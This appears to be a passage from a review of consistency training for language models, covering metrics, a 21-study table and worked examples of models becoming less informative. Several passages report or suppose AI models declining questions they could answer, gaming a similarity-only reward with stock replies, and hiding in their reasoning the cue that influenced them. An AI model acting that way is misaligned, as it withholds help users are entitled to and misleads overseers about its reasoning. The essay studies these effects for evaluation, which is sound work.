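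Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is not enough to judge such training. A model that answers 10 questions out of 2,500 and gets 7 right has the same accuracy as one that answers all 2,500 and gets 1,750 right. Tjandra and colleagues therefore combine the number of correct answers C, the number of incorrect answers I and the number of questions D into one measure, the accuracy-engagement distance:

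$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

Lower scores are better. The model that answers every question scores 0.30, while the one that answers ten questions scores 0.71, about the same as a model that always declines.

Training on semantic entropy modestly lowered the average distance, from 0.380 to 0.364 for sentence-length answers and from 0.467 to 0.428 for answers of a few words. Lower is better, but the distance combines accuracy with how often the model answers, so it doesn't show how often the model declined. A distance of 0.364 could mean answering every question with 64% accuracy, or answering 73% of them with 72% accuracy. The researchers plot correct and incorrect answers for some runs but don't tabulate the share of questions answered or the accuracy on those questions.

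How much a model withholds can depend on how researchers measure disagreement between its answers. An earlier method, R-Tuning-U, calculates entropy from the exact wording, so "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" count as different answers. Even at the highest threshold the researchers tried (2.25), a question counts as uncertain if all ten sampled answers are worded differently, as often happens with full sentences. On biomedical questions with sentence-length answers, this method raised the distance from 0.354 to 0.654, close to the score for always declining. The model had probably learned to decline many questions it could answer.

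### Similar answers to reworded questions

Raj and colleagues report that fine-tuning made models more than twice as consistent across rewordings. They had GPT-4 reword each question four ways, answer each version, shorten the answers to a word or two, and choose the best from a list that included the known correct answer. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on the results. These models learned to imitate GPT-4 instead of agreeing with their own answers, so this is not quite consistency training as defined here.

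Fine-tuning with the GPT-4 procedure raised Llama 3 8B's entailment score from 0.216 to 0.531 on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning without the procedure raised it to 0.501, so most of the gain came from something else, perhaps from learning a uniform style of answer. In a separate comparison on a larger mix of questions, training on data made without the shortening step gave a lower score, 0.253 compared with 0.305.

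Human labels suggest that the answers came to agree more in substance as well as style, but the effect was small. Accuracy for Llama 2 7B rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, and the share of answer pairs in which both answers were correct rose from 32.6% to 34.7%. The labeled answers came from a lighter form of fine-tuning, which raised the entailment score only from 0.218 to 0.265, so the labels don't cover the models that became twice as consistent.

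In one example from Raj and colleagues, Llama 2's answers became more consistent but less specific after training. Before training, the model said that the Earth is closest to the Sun around January 3 under one wording and around July 4 under another. Afterwards it answered "in January" and "around early January". The new answers no longer contradicted each other or gave the wrong month, but neither gave a specific day, although one added a figure for the distance. Raj and colleagues did not count claims or measure length or hedging, so it is unclear how common this was.

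Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland used reinforcement learning for the same purpose in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). Their models look up documents before answering. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to other wordings of the question:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

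Here n is the number of wordings, g is the number of answers sampled for each, and o_ij is the j-th answer to wording i. For short factual questions the researchers added a reward for accuracy, but for long answers they rewarded only similarity, so a model that gave the same stock reply every time would earn the highest possible reward. They recognise that a model can be "consistent yet unhelpful", repeating a generic or wrong answer.

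They measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared wording and ignores meaning. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's long answers to reworded questions from ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, scored 62.8 out of 100 with a judge model but 8.6 on BLEU. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in the wording, and using stock phrases is an easy way to make wording more similar.

The researchers report that consistency improved while accuracy held or rose. But accuracy is a poor check for lost detail, since an answer with two correct facts can be as accurate as one with ten. The fact counts described earlier all come from research on improving factual accuracy, where counting claims is common.

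### Hedging words

There is less direct evidence on hedging. Tian and colleagues noticed that their trained models used simpler, more direct sentences and fewer casual phrases. For Llama-1, GPT-4 rated the version trained with Wikipedia scores as less conversational than the original on 77.5% of 40 questions. This suggests that the trained models wrote more plainly rather than more cautiously, but the researchers did not count hedging phrases.

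In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine existing models, including GPT-5.4, choose such phrases, without training them. They gave the models samples from simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often did not follow the order of the underlying probabilities.

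A model that always picked "about as likely as not" would be perfectly consistent and would never put two phrases in the wrong order. The researchers therefore lower the calibration score of a model that leaves some phrases unused. More random sampling made the models considerably less consistent but slightly better calibrated. Part of the improvement in calibration may come from the scoring rule, since a model that chooses more randomly is likely to use more of the phrases.

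## How often do these studies measure informativeness?

Studies of consistency training almost always report accuracy, which captures part of informativeness. They seldom report how certain the trained model is, how often it refuses harmless requests, or how much information its written answers contain. In a sample of 21 studies, all reported some measure of accuracy, but only two tracked certainty and one reported calibration.

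### Counting the measures

A study qualified for the sample if it trained a language model to favour answers that agree with or logically fit its other answers, and then tested the model. Twenty of the 21 studies appear in earlier sections. They include work by Elazar and colleagues and by Raj and colleagues, which the survey by Novikova and colleagues lists among the "surprisingly few approaches" that make models more consistent. The study by Raj and colleagues fits the sample's criteria only loosely because its models learned to imitate GPT-4. The remaining study, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), came from a search for newer work and introduced rate matching.

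The rule excludes Burns and colleagues, who trained a separate probe, and Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded accurate forecasts. The sample is also incomplete. For example, it omits consistency alignment training, a 2024 method that the survey also lists, and the comparison of methods by Gautam and colleagues.

In the table, accuracy includes the share of an answer's claims that outside sources support. Balance means how often the model gives each answer, or a finding that it gives the same one every time. Certainty covers entropy, distance from one half and the share of samples that agree. Content means the number of facts in an answer or its length. "Partly" marks a measure that nearly fits the category. A dash means no such figure was found, but an appendix or a later version may contain one. The counts are therefore minimums, and they describe only this sample of studies.

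| Study | Accuracy | Balance of answers | Certainty | Calibration or Brier score | Refusals of harmless requests | Content of free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Asai and Hajishirzi | yes | – | partly | – | – | – |
| Elazar and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Tian and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
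| Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Calanzone and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Raj and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* | yes | – | – | – | – | partly |
| Irpan and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Zuo and colleagues | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Shafayat and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
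| Chen and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| *From the Inside Out* | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Africa and Mani | yes | – | – | – | partly | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Han and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | yes | yes | partly | – | – | – |
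| Imran and colleagues | yes | – | – | – | – | partly |
| **Number of "yes" marks** | **21** | **6** | **2** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Seven studies have a "yes" only for accuracy. The other 14 have exactly one more, so no study combines accuracy with two other measures.

Some of the "partly" marks are close calls. Asai and Hajishirzi printed probabilities for five example questions. Africa and Mani counted refusals, but only as a check on their misalignment test.

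A dash in the table is not always a shortcoming. Refusals hardly matter for a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" about an X-ray, and counting facts makes no sense for multiple-choice questions. But certainty is relevant to nearly every study in the table, and it is often easy to measure. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to make the same predictions when random noise disturbs its internal activity. One version of the method adds more noise when the model is less certain, so it already calculates the entropy of the model's predictions during training, which could be reported as a measure of certainty.

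### Shrinking every margin

Accuracy and flip rate can both stay the same while a model becomes much less certain. Suppose training multiplies every margin by the same positive number k:

$$m \to k\,m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-km}}$$

No margin changes sign, so the model's preferred answer to every question stays the same, as do its accuracy, flip rate and balance of answers. But the difference between the margins for two wordings is also multiplied by k.

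The X-ray question that MedGemma answered differently under two wordings shows the effect. The last column is a calculation with k = 0.2, not a result from the trained model.

| | Before training | Every margin multiplied by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there pleural effusion?" | 8.75 (over 99.9% "yes") | 1.75 (85% "yes") |
| "Is pleural fluid present?" | −0.625 (35% "yes") | −0.125 (47% "yes") |
| Margin difference | 9.375 | 1.875 |
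| Does the answer flip? | yes | yes |

The margin difference falls by 80%, but the model still contradicts itself.

Multiplying every margin by 0.2 would also reduce MedGemma's average margin difference from 1.63 to about 0.33, the fall that Sadanandan and Behzadan report. Smaller margins can't be the whole explanation, because flips fell too, but training could have both brought the two wordings closer together and shrunk the margins.

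The mean absolute margin, which is the average size of the margins regardless of sign, would show how much of the fall in the margin difference was due to shrinkage. Suppose this average was 4 before training, so the margin difference was about 41% of it. If the average was still 4 afterwards, the difference fell to 8% of it, and the margins for different wordings moved closer together. If the average fell to 0.8, the difference would still be 41% of it, and shrinkage could explain the whole fall. Sadanandan and Behzadan needed every margin to calculate the differences, so they could have reported this average without running the model again.

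The missing average also makes it harder to compare versions of the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained different layers and measured the results on 355 validation questions. The average margin difference fell from 1.87 to 0.26 when they trained the early layers, to 0.38 for the middle layers and to 0.70 for the late ones. All three versions eliminated flips. They conclude that training the early layers works best, but that version might have had the smallest margins.

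They recommend that developers report margins as well as flips, because a margin can shift a lot without changing sign. This is good advice, but developers should also report the average size of the margins alongside the difference between them.

### When answers are sampled

The argument about margins depends on the model always giving its most likely answer. If researchers sample answers instead, more certain models tend to get higher consistency scores, as in the earlier toy example.

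Imran and colleagues sampled one answer to each question with a misleading cue and one without. Their main measure is how often the model gives the suggested answer only when the cue is present. If b is the probability of that answer with the cue and u is its probability without, the expected rate is

$$b\,(1 - u)$$

Suppose the cue has no effect and the model guesses evenly among four options. It picks the cued option with probability 0.25 both with and without the cue, so it will still appear to follow the cue on about 19% of questions. If training made it certain of one answer to each question, that rate would fall to zero, although the cue had no influence before or after. Training could therefore seem to make a model resist cues when it has only made the model more certain.

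Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the cue's influence with random variation. They trained control models on prompts without cues, and these mostly behaved like the original models. It is therefore unlikely that ordinary fine-tuning produced the results by making the models more certain, but the researchers did not measure certainty directly.

### Text that agrees but says less

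Similarity scores for written answers have a different weakness. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that two summaries can be similar overall even though one has changed a name, a number or the conclusion. They split each text into segments and penalise those whose meaning changes most. This makes a changed detail harder to miss, but it doesn't penalise a model for leaving the detail out of every summary.

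*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports a judge model's rating of whether each answer was correct, along with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference answer and so might indicate whether detail has survived. The study also tested the two fine-tuning methods by Raj and colleagues and by the consistency alignment researchers. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the answers were several sentences long. Scores are out of 100.

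| Training | Overlap with reference (ROUGE) | Judged correct | Consistency of wording | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 61 | 14.2 | 53.2 |
| Reference answers | 36.8 | 22 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| Method of Raj and colleagues | 28.4 | 48 | 24.5 | 46.8 |
| Consistency alignment | 27.1 | 53 | 20.8 | 52.1 |
| Similarity between the model's own answers | 23.5 | 59 | 22.8 | 59.3 |

Training on reference answers gave the highest ROUGE overlap but by far the fewest correct answers, so ROUGE seems to reflect style more than content here. The last method lowered ROUGE by 3.4 points, which could mean the answers lost detail or only that their wording changed. Counting the facts in the answers would have distinguished the two.

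Written reasoning can also leave out something important without lowering accuracy. Imran and colleagues checked whether a model's response mentioned the cue on questions where the cue had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT made such mentions much less common, while rate matching mostly preserved them on cues not used in training. The control models' responses mentioned cues about as often as before, so the loss under BCT came from consistency training rather than from fine-tuning in general. Accuracy without cues was still slightly higher after BCT than before (16% compared with 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 14% compared with 11% for gpt-oss-20b).

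Those accuracies are too low to show much about balance. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. On six-option questions, a model that always chose the same letter would be right about 17% of the time if the correct letters were evenly spread. These models can't have collapsed to a single letter, because they still switched answers. But they could still have developed a preference for one letter without losing accuracy.

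### Relative consistency

A model that gets more questions right also tends to be consistent more often. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes a measure that accounts for this. It uses pairs of similar questions that can have different answers, such as which of two plant genera has more species and which has fewer. A model is consistent on a pair only if it gets both questions right.

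Suppose a test has n pairs and the model answers a of the 2n questions correctly. If those correct answers were scattered at random, the probability of getting exactly c pairs completely right would be

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the *c* complete pairs, then the pairs with one correct answer, and which answer in each of those is correct. The denominator counts the ways to choose *a* correct answers. Relative consistency is the probability of getting *c* or fewer complete pairs.

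With 5 pairs and 6 correct answers, for example, there are 210 possible arrangements. Of these, 80 have one complete pair, 120 have two and 10 have three. Relative consistency is 38% for a model with one complete pair, 95% for a model with two and 100% for a model with three.

The measure can reverse a comparison. Johnson and Marasović imagine two models that take a test with 100 pairs:

| | First model | Second model |
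|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Complete pairs | 45 | 55 |
| Complete pairs expected from accuracy alone | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

The second model is more useful because it gets more questions and more pairs right. But it has slightly fewer complete pairs than its accuracy would predict, so its higher consistency score doesn't show a stronger tendency to be consistent.

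When the two questions in each pair have opposite correct answers, relative consistency is good at detecting a model that always gives the same answer. A model that always says "yes" gets exactly one question right in every pair, so it never gets both right. With 100 pairs, its relative consistency is practically zero.

Pairs of rewordings don't provide this protection. If MedGemma had been equally accurate on both wordings and its errors had been independent, it would have flipped on about 27% of questions before training and 29% afterwards. It actually flipped on 14.6% and 4.4%, so better accuracy doesn't explain the fall. But the collapsed version that always said "Yes" would look even better on this comparison, because it never flipped, while its accuracy of about 50% would predict flips on half the questions.

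The measure also assumes that all questions are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is not true in practice. Suppose a model answers every question independently, with 90% accuracy on 50 easy pairs and 40% on 50 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 65%, like the first model's, but it gets both questions right in about 48 pairs on average. That gives it a relative consistency of over 99%, even though it makes no connection between the questions in a pair.

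On a large test, relative consistency can also reach its maximum too easily to show further change. Johnson and Marasović reanalyse an experiment by Dua and colleagues with 844 pairs, in which a new training method raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100% before and after, even though the consistency expected from accuracy alone rose from about 43% to 59%, which shrank the excess over that level from about 9 percentage points to 6.

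Relative consistency makes comparisons between models with different accuracy fairer, and it reveals some constant answers. It depends only on whether each answer is right, so it doesn't measure decisiveness. For example, multiplying every margin by 0.2 would leave it unchanged.

### Why accuracy checks might be enough

The case for relying on accuracy is that the worst side effects of consistency training usually lower it. On a balanced test, a model that gives every question the same answer scores about 50%, as MedGemma did after its collapse. A model that declines to answer also loses accuracy if researchers count missing answers as wrong.

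Accuracy checks can also show that training without labels has worked. The study of similarity rewards trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on trivia questions using only the similarity between its answers. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. A model that had learned to give a generic reply would have scored much lower. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that scores videos of robots. Penalizing the model for scoring the same video differently under different descriptions of the task made its scores more accurate and more consistent.

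Accuracy doesn't change when a model hedges but keeps the same preferred answers, whereas the Brier score can. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%. If training lowers that probability to 60%, accuracy stays at 80% but the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. Hedging worsens the score only when the model has good reason to be more certain, because an overconfident model can improve its score by lowering its probabilities.

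Together, accuracy and the Brier score would answer most of the concern on questions with known answers. In this sample, only Kim and colleagues reported calibration or a Brier score. The other 20 studies reported accuracy but neither of these.

### When there are no labels

Both checks require known answers, but much of the appeal of consistency training is that it can work without them. Researchers can test the trained model on separate labelled questions, but it might behave differently on the unlabelled ones. For example, it could answer trivia firmly but still hedge on open-ended questions, where vague answers are easier to give.

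The study of similarity rewards offers the most detailed advice for this situation. It uses a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, and recommends choosing its strength based on a judge model's verdicts on a small set of answers. The training reward is a poor guide because it keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker. The study also lists warning signs during training, including shorter answers, less varied wording, and wording that becomes more consistent while judged consistency falls.

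Shorter answers are the most useful of these signs for detecting vagueness, but the main results don't include answer length. The last sign would miss a model that learned to answer "it depends on many factors", because its answers would become more consistent in both wording and meaning. A judge might also accept that answer as correct.

The researchers also trained a model on one set of long-answer questions and tested it on another, in both directions. They reasoned that stock answers learned from the first set would be wrong on the second. Judged accuracy stayed at 74% in one direction and fell from 61% to 57% in the other. This is good evidence against stock answers tied to one dataset, but weaker evidence against general vagueness, which would carry over to new questions.

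Another approach is to change the meaning of the input and see whether the model responds. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions, using a measure called language share:

$$\frac{\text{success with the right instruction} - \text{success with a wrong instruction}}{\text{success with the right instruction}}$$

If a robot succeeds 80% of the time with the right instruction and 60% with a wrong one, its language share is 0.25. A robot that ignores instructions would have a share of zero, even though rewording them would never affect its behaviour. Calculating the share requires a way to tell whether the robot succeeded. For a language model, researchers could pair an X-ray question with a different patient's image and count how often the answer changes. They could detect a model that always answers "Yes" this way without knowing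 the correct answers.

Several measures in the table don't need labels either. Researchers can calculate entropy, distance from one half, the balance of answers, refusals and answer length from the model's output alone. These measures can show that a model has become less decisive on the unlabelled questions it trained on, but not whether its earlier confidence was justified.
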